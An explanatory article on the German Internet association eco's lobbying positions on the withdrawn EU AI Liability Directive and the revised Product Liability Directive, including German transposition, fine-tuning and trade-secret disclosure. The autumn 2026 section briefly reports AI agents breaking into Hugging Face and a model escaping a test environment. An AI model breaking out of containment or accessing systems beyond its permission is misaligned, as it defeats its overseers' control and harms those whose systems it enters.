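# eco, the German Internet industry association, on the EU's AI Liability Directive and revised Product Liability Directive

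## eco, the two liability proposals of 2022 and what became of them

eco, in full eco – Verband der Internetwirtschaft, is a German trade association of Internet companies that lobbies in Berlin and Brussels. It dates from 1995, and eco's *Position Paper on the European Commission’s proposal for a Directive* (2022) gives its membership as more than 1,100 companies. Since 2022 it has commented on two European Union laws about who pays when software or artificial intelligence (AI) causes harm. One of them, the AI Liability Directive, never became law: the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, proposed it in September 2022 and withdrew it in October 2025. The other, the revised Product Liability Directive, passed in 2024. It makes manufacturers pay for damage from defective products even if they took every care, it counts software as a product, and it applies from 9 December 2026.

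eco represents developers, software makers and operators of online platforms, the kinds of firms that people harmed by software will mostly sue. Its papers take a prospective defendant's view of the law, which shows in their positions on evidence and proof. But eco did not argue that AI firms should escape liability, and it wanted EU law to make the rules more uniform across Europe than the Commission had proposed.

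### Two routes to compensation

If a kettle's handle breaks off and the boiling water scalds its owner, she can sue the manufacturer under strict liability. She has to show that the kettle was defective, that she was injured and that the defect caused the injury, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If a repair shop had glued the handle back on the week before, a claim against the shop would normally be fault-based, so she would have to show that the repairer failed to take the care the law requires and that this failure caused the burn.

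Fault is harder to prove when an AI system goes wrong. Someone denied a loan because of a bank's scoring software may suspect discrimination, but the bank or the developer holds the records that could prove it, and even they may not know why the system gave that score.

On 28 September 2022 the Commission made two proposals, one for each route. The AI Liability Directive would have covered fault-based claims. The European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, a running record of the file, describes the aim as giving people harmed by AI the same protection as people harmed by other technologies. The directive would have let national courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems, meaning those whose uses are subject to the strictest duties in the AI Act, the EU's safety law for AI. Once a claimant had met certain conditions, courts could also have presumed that the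 defendant's fault caused the harm, unless the defendant disproved it. Parliament had asked for more in 2020, when it called for strict liability for the operators of high-risk AI.

The second proposal revised the existing EU rules on strict liability for products. Cristina Frattone, in Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025), explains that the revised Product Liability Directive covers injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not purely financial loss or violations of personality rights. People who suffer these excluded harms, like the rejected loan applicant, still depend on national law, where the AI Liability Directive would have helped them.

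### eco's line from 2022 to 2025

eco published its position paper on 28 November 2022, two months after the proposal, which it misdates to 28 October. It supported the Commission's plan in principle, because common rules could give AI providers legal certainty across Europe and consumers more confidence in their products. It then attached conditions, some on evidence and proof, and two on the design of the law as a whole.

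eco wanted the EU to pursue the AI Liability Directive only after passing the AI Act. The draft directive took its main definitions, including that of high-risk AI, from the AI Act, which would also set manufacturers' obligations to users, such as transparency. eco argued that companies could hardly assess what the liability rules would mean for them while negotiators could still change those definitions and obligations.

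This seems right, because a fault-based claim needs a breached duty, and Frattone notes that the AI Act's obligations give judges a benchmark for the care the law requires. The EU also followed the order eco had asked for, though nothing shows that eco's paper was the reason. Parliament suspended work on the file until the EU had adopted the AI Act, and in July 2024 the Commission sent an updated text that matched the Act's wording. By then, however, opponents in Parliament wanted to see how the Act worked in practice before they discussed liability at all, a longer wait than eco had proposed.

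eco's other condition was uniformity. An EU directive sets goals that each member state writes into its own law, whereas a regulation applies directly and in the same words everywhere. eco objected to two clauses. Article 1(3), as eco quotes it, left it to national law to say who bears the burden of proof, how certain a court has to be and what counts as fault, except where the directive's own articles on evidence and causation provided otherwise. Article 1(4) allowed member states to go beyond the directive in making claims easier. eco feared that both would fragment the market that the directive was supposed to unify. It asked for a common understanding of the duty of care, and for an evaluation of which parts could go into a regulation.

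eco had a point about the text, and Frattone, who is far more sympathetic to claimants, makes much the same point on Verfassungsblog. She argues that the draft's vague thresholds put harmonisation at risk and that it did not say what fault or a duty of care means in an accident involving AI. Companies would still have needed a specialist in the law of each country. eco's objection to Article 1(4) was probably also partly self-interested. By eco's own description, the clause let states depart from the common rules in the claimant's favour, so a uniform regulation would have capped liability as well as setting a minimum. eco did not openly argue for a cap, but its members would have gained from one.

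eco's remedy is politically difficult because EU states have long struggled to agree on common rules for damages claims. They failed to agree even on a draft that left most of the substance to national law, and a regulation that also defined fault would have required them to agree on more. A study by Parliament's research service, published in September 2024, did recommend replacing the directive with a regulation on software liability in general. But the study also discussed mixing fault-based with strict liability, and eco's next paper tends toward the opposite position.

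That paper, a set of guidelines on AI from 26 September 2023, has only a few sentences on liability. eco (2023) accepted that AI raises new questions for product liability and that lawmakers should address them for the sake of legal certainty and trust. It said the answers must build on the established principles of product liability and must not create stricter or more far-reaching requirements for developers of AI systems.

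eco wanted AI developers to face the same requirements as everyone else. It is not obvious how this fits with its support for the AI Liability Directive, whose purpose was to add rules for AI. Part of the explanation may be that eco did not clearly separate the two proposals. Its 2022 paper describes the AI Liability Directive as a modernisation of product liability law, which was the purpose of the revised Product Liability Directive. But eco and the Commission also disagreed about what equal treatment means, because the Commission wanted victims of AI to have the same protection as other victims. If AI is as easy to investigate as other products, one set of rules achieves both aims. If it is much harder to investigate, identical rules leave victims of AI worse off, and somebody has to decide which kind of equality matters more. In its 2022 paper, eco acknowledged that causation is usually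 easier to prove for products without AI, which was the premise of the Commission's case.

When eco returned to the subject, the revised Product Liability Directive was already law and Germany had to transpose it into national law. The justice ministry circulated a draft in 2025, and eco's *Stellungnahme zum Referentenentwurf des Bundesministeriums der Justiz und für Verbraucherschutz* (2025), a three-page statement of 9 October, expressly welcomed that the draft adopted the directive essentially unchanged. eco was repeating its 2022 argument for uniformity, this time for strict liability. It called European rules the right approach, particularly for software.

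However, eco expected the reform to add costs for business, through extra paperwork from the disclosure rules and from the burden of proof placed on manufacturers. It conceded that these costs came from the EU and not from the German ministry. eco gave no figures, so the size of the burden is unknown. The Bundesrat (2026), the chamber that represents Germany's state governments, also opened its comment on the later bill with the financial burden on manufacturers, especially component makers.

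eco gave the AI Liability Directive conditional support, whereas Bitkom, the larger and better-known lobby for the digital industry, was glad to see it withdrawn. In heise online's *EU Commission withdraws ePrivacy Regulation and AI Liability Directive*, Bitkom board member Susanne Dehmel argues that the AI Act and the product liability rules already give enough legal certainty, and that regulating the same thing twice would burden smaller firms in particular. Timing explains some of the difference. eco was writing in 2022, when the revised Product Liability Directive was only a proposal, while Bitkom was commenting in 2025, when software makers already knew that strict liability was coming.

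The BDI, the federation of German industry, was more critical of the German law than eco. In its entry in the Lobbyregister (2026), the public register in which lobbyists in Germany declare their aims, it complains that the changes tilt a balanced system against industry and invite abusive lawsuits. eco first welcomed the law and then listed its concerns. The two still made some of the same requests, such as a narrow reading of the new duties and better protection for trade secrets.

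### The withdrawal

The Commission adopted its 2025 work programme on 11 February 2025 and listed the AI Liability Directive among the proposals it planned to withdraw. The reason given in the annex, as quoted by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, was "No foreseeable agreement". The Commission added that it would assess whether to table another proposal or choose a different approach. *Lawmakers reject Commission decision to scrap planned AI liability rules* (Kroet, 2025) reports that the Commission initially left open the possibility of keeping the proposal if Parliament and the Council, where the national governments sit, did extensive work on it over the coming year.

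Many people doubted that this was the full explanation. US Vice President JD Vance had just criticised European regulation at the AI Action Summit in Paris, and Euractiv's headline on the withdrawal placed it after his criticism (Datta and Hartmann, 2025). Brando Benifei, an Italian Social Democrat who had co-led Parliament's work on the AI Act, spoke of pressure from "global allies" as well as from industry. Axel Voss, the German Christian Democrat in charge of the liability proposal in Parliament, blamed industry lobbyists and told the IAPP that the Commission had given in to big technology companies.

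None of this proves American influence, and the proposal was in trouble well before the summit. Frattone says US opposition may have played a part, but that the prospects had not looked good earlier either. By late 2024 the member states had held only preliminary discussions, and members of Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee disagreed about whether Europe needed the law. heise online traces the trouble back to 2023, when negotiators who foresaw it added further rules on software to the Product Liability Directive.

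The deadlock explains the timing of the withdrawal less well. Poland, which chaired the Council in the first half of 2025, had said it was interested in continuing, and the member states had not officially settled their position. The Commission had promised to cut red tape, so it had its own reasons to withdraw the proposal, with or without encouragement from Washington. That seems the most likely explanation, but it is an inference from the timing.

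CCIA Europe, a lobby for technology companies, and Bitkom welcomed the decision. In early April 2025 the consumer organisation BEUC, Article 19, Mozilla and other groups wrote to the Commission to ask for new rules. According to Kroet in *Commission should work on new AI Liability rules, civil society groups say*, they argued that some national laws protect victims of AI adequately and others do not, so a person's chance of compensation depends on where they live.

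This is eco's fragmentation argument from the claimant's side, and practitioners disagree about how much fragmentation matters. Peter Craddock, a lawyer at Keller and Heckman, told the IAPP that people who suffer discrimination through AI can still sue under national law, and that differences between countries usually have little effect on the outcome. Ani Nozadze, a compliance specialist, expected a patchwork of national rules that would cost small firms most. Frattone agrees with those who see large differences between countries, but she thinks the withdrawal hurts victims more than companies, since the directive would have done little to simplify the law that companies face. If she is right, eco's members lost little when the directive was withdrawn.

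Parliament protested and then gradually let the matter drop. A week after the announcement, the party coordinators on its Internal Market Committee voted to keep working on the rules, though Andreas Schwab, from the same party group as Voss, already wanted to concentrate on the AI Act and revisit the liability rules in two years. In April, the Legal Affairs Committee questioned Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, at length. Agence Europe reported the session under the title *Henna Virkkunen evasive in response to criticism*. On 20 May, however, the Internal Market Committee rejected the Commission's text outright by 32 votes to 15 (Agence Europe, *MEPs deem directive on AI liability “premature” and “superfluous”*).

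The Commission formally withdrew the AI Liability Directive proposal on 6 October 2025, according to *Artificial intelligence liability directive*, a timeline by the European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body. Parliament could still have asked the EU's Court of Justice to annul the decision. The European Parliament's *Minutes* (2025) show that its Legal Affairs Committee recommended against this on 3 December, by 20 votes to 2 with one abstention. Frattone had already predicted that the Court would probably uphold any decision for which the Commission gave adequate reasons, so the vote does not show that the committee approved of the withdrawal.

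eco's published papers do not show what it thought of the AI Liability Directive's withdrawal. Its statement on the German draft, sent three days after the formal withdrawal, does not mention the directive. heise online quotes Bitkom but nobody from eco, and the IAPP's and Kroet's reports do not quote eco either. Bitkom was satisfied, but its reaction does not indicate eco's, because the two associations had started from such different positions. eco may have been relieved, because it had disliked the rules on proof, or disappointed, because it had wanted uniform law.

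### The debate of autumn 2026 and the German law

A year later liability was back on the agenda, mainly because of accidents with AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes how such incidents revived the question of who is responsible for harm that a system causes during testing, before it goes on sale. Virkkunen held in October that the AI Act is enough to deal with the risks from autonomous agents.

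Members of Parliament called for the AI Liability Directive's return, and the full chamber debated it on 22 October 2026. *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) reports that Commissioner Jozef Síkela defended the Commission, saying it had supported the directive but the Council was very reluctant and nobody expected an agreement soon. He added that the AI Act and the revised Product Liability Directive already cover certain aspects of liability. In an interview that month, Benifei countered that fines under the AI Act punish a company without compensating anyone, and that victims still face the problem of proving fault and causation.

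The split ran through the centrist majority that supports Commission President Ursula von der Leyen. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that the Social Democrats' Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal a big mistake, while Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook. In the same debate, Voss again departed from the party line by proposing an international inspection regime for AI that would include liability requirements.

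Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said that people hold the manufacturer liable when a phone charger explodes, and asked why AI companies should avoid liability. As an argument for reviving the AI Liability Directive, this is weaker than it sounds, because the charger is a case of strict liability for a defective product, which the revised Product Liability Directive extends to software. Her other demand, for a liability act that also covers the testing and development of AI, is harder to answer. Product liability concerns products that a company has put on the market or into service, and a company may have done neither with a model that breaks out of a test environment.

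While Brussels argued over the abandoned AI Liability Directive, Germany was finishing its law to implement the revised Product Liability Directive. The Bundesrat adopted its comments on the federal government's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, on 30 January 2026, and the Bundestag gave the bill its first reading on 4 March. The Bundestag's legal committee held a public hearing on 13 April. eco continued its lobbying. Its Lobbyregister entry of 29 June, *Gesetz zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), repeats the summary of its 2025 statement word for word and shows that eco had sent the statement to the justice ministry and to party groups and members of the Bundestag.

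The Bundestag voted on the bill on 8 October 2026, as Hausding (2026) had announced in *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*. The governing coalition confirmed that week in a press release, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), that the bill had passed. A German statute also needs the Federal President's signature and publication in the Federal Law Gazette. Nicolas (2026), writing in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* on 1 December, gives no date for either step but treats the law's start on 9 December as settled. Nicolas calls the law the first comprehensive overhaul of German product liability since 1989.

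According to PwC's *Einführung der Produkthaftung für Software* (2026), the bill applies to products that companies place on the market from 9 December 2026. The old rules continue to apply to products already on the market by then, so German courts will work with both sets of rules for some years.

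## Which software, which companies and which damage are covered

eco once wanted to keep strict liability away from most software. In eco's *Haftung für IT-Sicherheit* (2019), a paper on who should pay for security flaws, the association accepted liability without fault only as an absolute exception, to protect interests as important as life or health. It argued that developers often cannot ship complex software free of errors and have limited control over it once it runs on a customer's machine. A security hole was therefore a poor reason to hold a company liable, and how the company dealt with the hole mattered more. eco could imagine applying the ideas behind product liability to an operating system that comes pre-installed on a device, but on the whole it saw no pressing need for new liability laws.

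The EU went much further. By October 2025, when eco commented on the German draft, it no longer disputed that software should count as a product. It objected to where the new liability begins and ends, and the law already contains several of the limits eco asked for. The main exception is the fine-tuning of AI models, where eco's objection has merit.

### Software, AI systems and their manufacturers

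The European Parliament and Council's *Liability for defective products* (2024), the text of the revised Product Liability Directive, lists software as a product, along with movable objects, raw materials, electricity and digital manufacturing files such as templates for 3D printers. Software counts whether it sits on a device, runs in the cloud or comes as a subscription service. The recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, give apps, firmware and AI systems as examples. They exclude information, such as the content of an e-book, and source code on its own.

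A manufacturer is anyone who develops or makes a product, has someone else design or make it, or puts their own name or trademark on it. Providers of AI systems count as manufacturers. The maker of a defective component is liable alongside the maker of the whole product, and the injured person can claim the full sum from either. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, its importer and its authorised representative in the EU are also liable. If there is neither, the company that stores and ships the product is liable. A company that builds a small software firm's code into its own product can agree by contract not to recover the compensation from that firm, but the agreement does not bind the injured person.

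Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside a commercial activity. The exemption ends if they charge for it, or if they take personal data in return and use the data for anything beyond improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. If a carmaker builds a volunteer project's code into its braking system, only the carmaker is liable for defects in that code. In 2019 eco asked that people who publish source code for free be able to exclude liability except for intent and gross negligence. The directive exempts them from strict liability. It is less clear whether the exemption covers a company that gives away an AI model to attract paying customers, since free supply can still be commercial.

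The German section numbers below come from the bill that the federal government sent to the Bundestag in February 2026. According to Hausding, the legal committee issued a report and a recommendation on the bill before the vote in October, so the adopted law may differ in detail.

eco objected that neither the directive nor § 2 of the German draft defines "software" or "artificial intelligence", and that referring to the AI Act does not settle the matter. It wanted the German government to press for binding EU guidelines. The definitions are indeed missing. The Bundesregierung presents the gap on software as an advantage, because it leaves the law open to future technology.

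Defining AI would change little, because none of the directive's articles depends on the term. A court does not have to decide whether a program is AI before it holds the maker liable, and a spreadsheet and a neural network come under the same rules. Whether to define software is a harder question, because information is not a product and the two can be hard to distinguish. If an app identifies a poisonous mushroom as edible, lawyers will disagree about whether that is a software defect or wrong information.

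VDA, the German carmakers' association, addressed the line between software and digital content more precisely than eco did. In *Referentenentwurf des Bundesministeriums der Justiz und für Verbraucherschutz zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, it asked for a clause in § 2 stating that simple digital content is not software. The government's bill has no such clause, though its explanatory notes exclude the content of media files and e-books.

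eco's complaint about § 4 was that related services are not products in the classic sense. A related service is a digital service without which a product could not perform one of its functions, such as the live traffic data in a navigation system. But the European Parliament and Council did not classify these services as products either. The directive treats them as components, and only if the manufacturer connected them to the product or agreed that someone else could. Internet access is expressly not a related service, an exclusion that should please an association of Internet companies.

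On whether it is fair to make service providers liable, eco mentioned only "potential difficulties". The German federal government gives the example of a self-driving car that crashes because its navigation service fails. If the carmaker had agreed to the connection, both the carmaker and the service provider are liable. It would be odd to exempt the provider when the maker of a faulty brake cable would have to pay. The provider has a defence if the fault lay in the car's design or the carmaker's instructions.

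### Updates, modifications and fine-tuning

The maker of a kettle can escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the kettle went on the market, but software makers often cannot, because a manufacturer keeps control of a product for as long as it can supply updates. During that time it is also liable for later defects caused by its software, a related service or the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe.

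eco warned that the duty to supply security updates must not cost manufacturers their existing certifications. Strictly speaking there is no such duty, since the recitals make clear that the directive obliges nobody to provide updates. In practice the difference is small, because a manufacturer that leaves a dangerous hole open may have to pay for the injuries that follow. But whether a patched product needs a new certificate depends on the certification rules, which the directive does not touch. If those rules punish companies for patching, eco is right to complain, but a liability law is the wrong place to fix it. In 2019 eco had itself proposed that manufacturers should have to supply security updates for a period based on the product's life cycle.

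In *Referentenentwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2025), Bitkom wanted companies to be liable for a missing update only where a law requires that update, and the manufacturer's control over software to end, at the latest, when the software is discontinued. The government's bill contains neither limit, so a company that could still patch an old product but has stopped doing so can still be liable, usually until ten years after the product went on the market. However, a court can reduce or dismiss the claim if the owner fails to install an available update, which eco had asked for in 2019.

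eco also feared that courts would be too quick to treat security updates and small functional changes as substantial modifications under § 5. The directive refers first to product safety law. Only where that law sets no threshold does the directive's own test apply, and a change has to meet both parts of it. It must alter the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee. It must also create a new hazard, change the nature of the hazard or raise the level of risk.

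An ordinary security patch meets neither condition. One recital presents the conditions as alternatives, which gives eco's worry some support, but the German bill requires both.

Whether an update counts as a substantial modification also matters less to the original manufacturer than eco suggested. If a company's own update makes its product defective and the defect injures someone, the company is liable either way. The classification does affect the time limit, because claims normally expire ten years after the product went on the market and a substantial modification restarts that period. A substantial modification could probably also bring an old product under the new law, since the directive treats the modified product as a new one.

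The label matters most when somebody other than the manufacturer makes the change. With AI this often happens through fine-tuning, in which a company trains a finished model further on its own data. Suppose a chain of physiotherapy clinics buys an AI system that sets the resistance on exercise machines. It fine-tunes the system on its patients' records, and the system then sets a weight far too high and injures a customer's shoulder. Assuming that the system was defective and that the defect caused the injury, strict liability would fall as follows:

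| The fine-tuning is | Clinic chain | Developer of the AI system |
|---|---|---|
| not a substantial modification | not liable as a modifier | liable, unless the defect arose later and outside its control |
| substantial, without the developer's consent | liable as a manufacturer, unless the defect lies in a part it did not affect | liable at least for defects the system already had |
| substantial, with the developer's consent | not liable as a modifier | liable, including for defects that the fine-tuning caused |

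The clinic chain could also count as a manufacturer just because it put its own brand on the system. Whether or not strict liability applies, the customer may have a claim under her contract with the clinic or under national rules on fault.

eco complained that the law does not clearly settle which row applies, and this is its strongest objection to the scope of the law. If the developer expected clinics to fine-tune the system and covered this in its risk assessment, the change is probably not substantial. If the clinics had taken a general-purpose chatbot and trained it to control exercise machines, it probably would be. Many real cases will fall somewhere in between, and the answer then depends partly on a risk assessment that the developer wrote and the clinics may never have seen. The clinics' special defence is hard to use as well, because fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour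 in areas that have nothing to do with the new data.

It is also unclear what counts as the developer's consent. Bitkom noticed that the German draft uses the word *Einverständnis* (agreement), which is looser than the authorisation or consent that the directive requires. The clinics could argue that the developer knew about the fine-tuning and tolerated it, which would shift liability back to the developer. The German government kept the word because the alternatives suggest formal legal declarations in German law. It adds in its notes that a manufacturer does not agree to an added component merely by making the connection technically possible or by not forbidding it. A developer that sells customers a fine-tuning tool does more than that, and a court could well treat the sale as consent.

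The customer may even have no strict liability claim against either company. If the fine-tuning is not substantial and the developer has no control over the copy that the clinics downloaded, the developer may be able to show that the defect arose later. eco presented the uncertainty as a threat to innovation and investment, but it is at least as bad for the injured customer, which makes eco's request for clear guidelines more persuasive.

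### Online platforms

eco described platforms as mere intermediaries with no influence over how the products they list are made or how safe they are. It argued that liability like a manufacturer's would be disproportionate, above all for small platforms that cannot check every product. It therefore wanted § 13 to apply only if a platform actually acts as the supplier or has substantial control over the offer.

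The rule is already roughly that narrow. A platform that is only a marketplace is liable if it presents the product, or otherwise enables the sale, in a way that would lead an average consumer to believe that the platform or a trader under its control is the supplier. This condition comes from the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online intermediaries. Even then, the platform can avoid liability if, within a month of the injured person's request, it names a responsible company in the EU or the business that supplied it with the product.

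If a hair dryer catches fire, a marketplace that clearly showed who was selling it is not liable. A marketplace that sold it under its own logo might be liable, but only if it cannot say where the hair dryer came from. To avoid liability, small platforms have to make clear who the seller is or keep records of their suppliers, but they do not have to test products.

One difference from eco's proposal remains. eco wanted liability to depend on the platform's actual role, but under the law it also depends on what a consumer would believe. The law's version seems fairer, because the platform designs its own pages and the buyer can only go by what they show. In June 2026, four months after the government had set out these conditions in its bill, eco still criticised the extended liability of platforms in its Lobbyregister entry.

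### Psychological harm, lost data and the end of the caps

The revised Product Liability Directive covers damage to mental health, but eco considered the limits of such damage hard to define. The association argued that the psychological effects of using software or AI are difficult to foresee, and that without a clear definition, liability would grow beyond what consumer protection requires.

The directive covers psychological harm only if it is medically recognised. According to the recitals, a doctor must have certified the harm, and it must affect the victim's general state of health and be serious enough that it could require treatment. Courts should take the World Health Organization's classification of diseases into account. Someone who is merely upset by a chatbot would not be compensated. The German government adds that the rule matches the settled case law of Germany's Federal Court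 of Justice, so German companies were not facing liability for a new category of harm.

eco's point about foreseeability is better, since a conversation can affect two users very differently. But it concerns whether the product was defective and whether it caused the illness, and a tighter definition of illness would not help with either. The European Parliament and Council also rejected unpredictability as a general excuse: a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm this behaviour causes.

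On data, eco argued that private and professional use are often hard to separate, and lawmakers had already moved in its direction. The Commission's original proposal, which appears in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495*, covered lost data unless the owner used it exclusively for professional purposes. The final directive excludes data with any professional use, even if the owner also uses it privately. If a faulty update wipes a freelancer's laptop, she can claim for her holiday photos but not for an address book that she also uses for work. There will still be disputes about whether individual files were used for work. For physical property, the directive excludes only things used exclusively for work.

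Not every deleted file leads to compensation, because an owner who can restore it from a backup at no cost has not automatically suffered a loss. The German bill puts the limit on professional data in § 1. The provision eco attacked, § 14, covers how damages are calculated and lets the owner demand the cost of restoring the data instead of leaving the repair to the manufacturer.

The reform also removed two limits on compensation. Under the old German law, people had to bear the first 500 euros of property damage themselves, and a manufacturer's total liability for personal injury was capped. The directive forbids member states to reintroduce a cap. Bitkom accepted that Germany had no choice but called the change questionable. It argued that the cap had been a fair exchange for liability without fault, and that removing it would make insurance, and therefore products, more expensive.

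eco's 2025 statement does not mention the caps. This is surprising, because in 2019 eco had insisted that the extent of liability must be in proportion to the liable company's economic interest. A small developer whose cheap app injures many people now has unlimited liability. That seems a more serious risk to eco's smaller members than an argument over an address book.

### Discrimination and other harm outside the directive

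In 2022 eco had also objected to the scope of the AI Liability Directive. The proposal relied on the AI Act's draft definition of AI, which eco thought too broad because it could include products that are not classic AI applications. This objection mattered more than eco's later complaint about the German draft, because only people harmed by an AI system would have received the directive's help with evidence and proof. Whether a program counted as AI could therefore have decided a case. A narrower definition would have spared some companies, but it would still have treated victims differently depending on what kind of program had harmed them. The revised Product Liability Directive avoids this by covering all software.

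eco's other request was to leave out non-material damage, such as discrimination. It called protection against discrimination important, but gave several reasons against including it. It can be impossible to prove that an AI system treated someone unequally, so companies might face unjustified accusations. Developers cannot easily eliminate every error from complex, adaptive systems. And other laws, such as anti-discrimination law, already deal with the problem.

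The difficulty of proof is a weak reason for the exclusion, because the directive was proposed to address it. The rejected loan applicant may have a right under anti-discrimination law but lack the records to enforce it. The point about unavoidable errors is also weaker than it looks, because the AI Liability Directive concerned claims based on fault. A developer that had taken proper care would have had a defence, even if it had to do more to prove it. Discrimination can also cause material damage, since the applicant loses money if she has to borrow elsewhere at a higher interest rate.

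eco's best argument is that a company can suffer from an accusation even if the claim eventually fails. But this supports a strict test for weak claims more than it supports excluding discrimination altogether.

The withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive has in effect given eco the exclusion it wanted, because people cannot claim for discrimination alone under the revised Product Liability Directive. They can claim for pain and suffering where national law allows it, but only if it results from damage that the directive covers, such as an injury. VDA wanted § 14 of the German law to expressly exclude discrimination, invasions of privacy and purely financial loss. The government's bill does not, but its list of covered harms in § 1 has the same effect. The loan applicant can still use anti-discrimination law, or data protection law if the bank misused her data, but she lacks the help with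 evidence that the withdrawn directive would have given her.

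## Disclosure of evidence and the protection of trade secrets

The customer with the injured shoulder can describe what the exercise machine did, but she probably cannot show why. The machine's logs would show which version of the software was running, what data it had about her and what weight it calculated. The developer's test reports might show that the developer had seen similar errors before, and the fine-tuning records might show that the clinics caused them. The companies she wants to sue hold all of this evidence. The German government cites this information gap as its reason for § 19 of the German bill, which lets courts order a defendant to disclose evidence.

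Ordinary German civil procedure closes only part of the gap. Each side must present its own facts and evidence, and German courts have long refused to let claimants search an opponent's files in the hope of finding a case. Under §§ 142 to 144 of the Code of Civil Procedure, a court can order a party to produce documents, files or objects. But § 142 covers only documents that a party has referred to, and the customer can hardly refer to a test report that she does not know exists. The court is also free to refuse the order.

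In its *Stellungnahme zum BMJV-Referentenentwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2025), the German bar association (Deutscher Anwaltverein) calls § 19 of the draft law a fundamental change to the German law of damages. It adds that antitrust law already contains a similar disclosure claim, so the idea is not entirely new to German courts.

### What each rule allows

Article 3 of the European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), the draft AI Liability Directive, would have let people seek evidence before they sued. Someone who suspected that a high-risk AI system had harmed them would first have had to ask for the evidence from the system's provider or from a business that used it, such as a bank. If the company refused, a court could have ordered disclosure, provided the person presented enough facts and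 evidence to make a claim for damages plausible. Once a lawsuit was under way, the claimant could also have requested evidence from companies that were not defendants, but only after making every proportionate attempt to get it from the defendant. Courts could also have ordered companies to preserve evidence, such as logs that software would otherwise delete after a few weeks.

The Commission limited the rule to high-risk systems because the AI Act requires detailed records only for those. The Act gives injured people no right to see the records, and Article 3 would have given them a way to seek access without making other companies keep equally detailed files. The rejected loan applicant would have benefited, since the AI Act treats credit scoring as high-risk. The clinics' customer might not have, because a system that sets weights on exercise machines may well not be high-risk.

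Article 9 of the revised Product Liability Directive and § 19 of the German bill cover all products, but they apply only after the customer has filed a lawsuit, and § 19 lets her obtain evidence only from a defendant. If she makes her claim plausible, the court must order disclosure of the relevant evidence, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. Likewise, if the defendant shows that it needs evidence for its defence, such as her medical records, the court orders her to disclose it. The court can also require either side to present the evidence in an easily understandable form, if the cost is proportionate. A developer could then have to explain its logs instead of handing over a raw database.

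Having to sue first is a serious drawback in Germany, where the loser normally pays the winner's legal costs. *Anlagenkonvolut zum Wortprotokoll der 31. Sitzung vom 13. April 2026* (Kulaga, Methmann and colleagues, 2026) contains written opinions submitted for the Bundestag's hearing on the bill. In his opinion, Felix Methmann of the consumer federation vzbv asked for a right to disclosure before a lawsuit, modelled on antitrust law. The directive allows such national rules, but the government chose not to add one. Methmann also wanted the authorities that monitor product safety to check their files for relevant information and disclose it. Both measures would help people decide whether to sue, which was the best feature of the abandoned Article 3.

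### How plausible a claim must be

In 2022 eco accepted disclosure in principle. It said consumers would trust AI products more if they could more easily enforce their claims for damage. It called the plausibility test an important limitation and asked for clear rules on the criteria, which the Commission's draft lacked.

vzbv's *Achtung Haftung!* (2022), published on the same day as eco's paper, criticises the same test from the claimant's side. vzbv accepts that a claimant might pass it in an obvious case, such as an injury from a malfunctioning robot, but is much less optimistic about discrimination. If an insurer uses software to detect fraud from people's facial expressions, and the software reads dark-skinned faces less accurately, a customer may be unable to make that plausible from outside. She might need an expert report just to obtain the documents the expert should be examining.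 She would also have to show that the system was high-risk, although the provider could put the relevant marking in the accompanying documents, where few people would see it.

eco feared weak claims and vzbv feared that good claims would fail, but both had found the same gap in the draft. Clearer criteria could have helped both sides, depending on how strict they were.

The German bill does not define plausibility either. According to Kulaga, who represented the chamber of commerce organisation DIHK at the hearing, the government's notes equate it with a conclusive application, one whose alleged facts would justify the claim if true. The notes also refer to antitrust case law. Methmann welcomed the lack of a fixed threshold because some consumers know far more about their case than others. DIHK wanted the bill to say that claimants must identify the evidence as specifically as § 142 of the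 Code of Civil Procedure requires.

DIHK's proposal would bring back much of the problem that § 19 is supposed to solve. The rule in antitrust law is better. It requires claimants to describe the evidence as precisely as they can from facts they can find out with reasonable effort. The clinics' customer could then ask for the logs of her session and any tests for excessive weights without knowing any file names, but she could not ask for everything the developer has ever written about the product. Such a rule would give eco a clearer criterion without requiring claimants to know what only the defendant knows.

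### Who decides what is a trade secret

eco's boldest request in 2022 concerned trade secrets. eco argued that the evidence would most likely be in the algorithms of AI products, and that for many AI companies these are the foundation of the business. Under Article 3(4), the court would have decided what was confidential. eco thought that judges might get this wrong and expose developers' secrets, so it wanted the companies themselves to decide what counts as a trade secret. It considered this important enough to repeat in its conclusion.

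The effect of eco's proposed change depends on what eco meant by it. The European Commission's text did not exempt trade secrets from disclosure. The court had to consider them when deciding whether disclosure was proportionate, and if it ordered disclosure, it could restrict who saw them. If the change had only let companies decide what counted as a trade secret, some trials might have been too secretive. But eco also asked for "full protection" of trade secrets. If that meant keeping them out of the proceedings, a defendant could have withheld a document that proved the claim.

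Even the milder version is hard to defend. A developer knows better than a judge what a competitor could do with a file, but it also benefits when the claimant's side sees less. It would therefore have an incentive to label too much as secret, and nobody could correct it. The law also defines a trade secret as information that is secret, is valuable because it is secret, and that the company has taken reasonable steps to protect. A company can explain to the court why its files meet these conditions, but the court should decide whether they do.

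eco was right that courts can misjudge technical material. A judge might think a configuration file trivial when it would save a competitor months of work. But an independent expert can correct such a mistake without having an interest in the outcome, and German courts can already appoint one.

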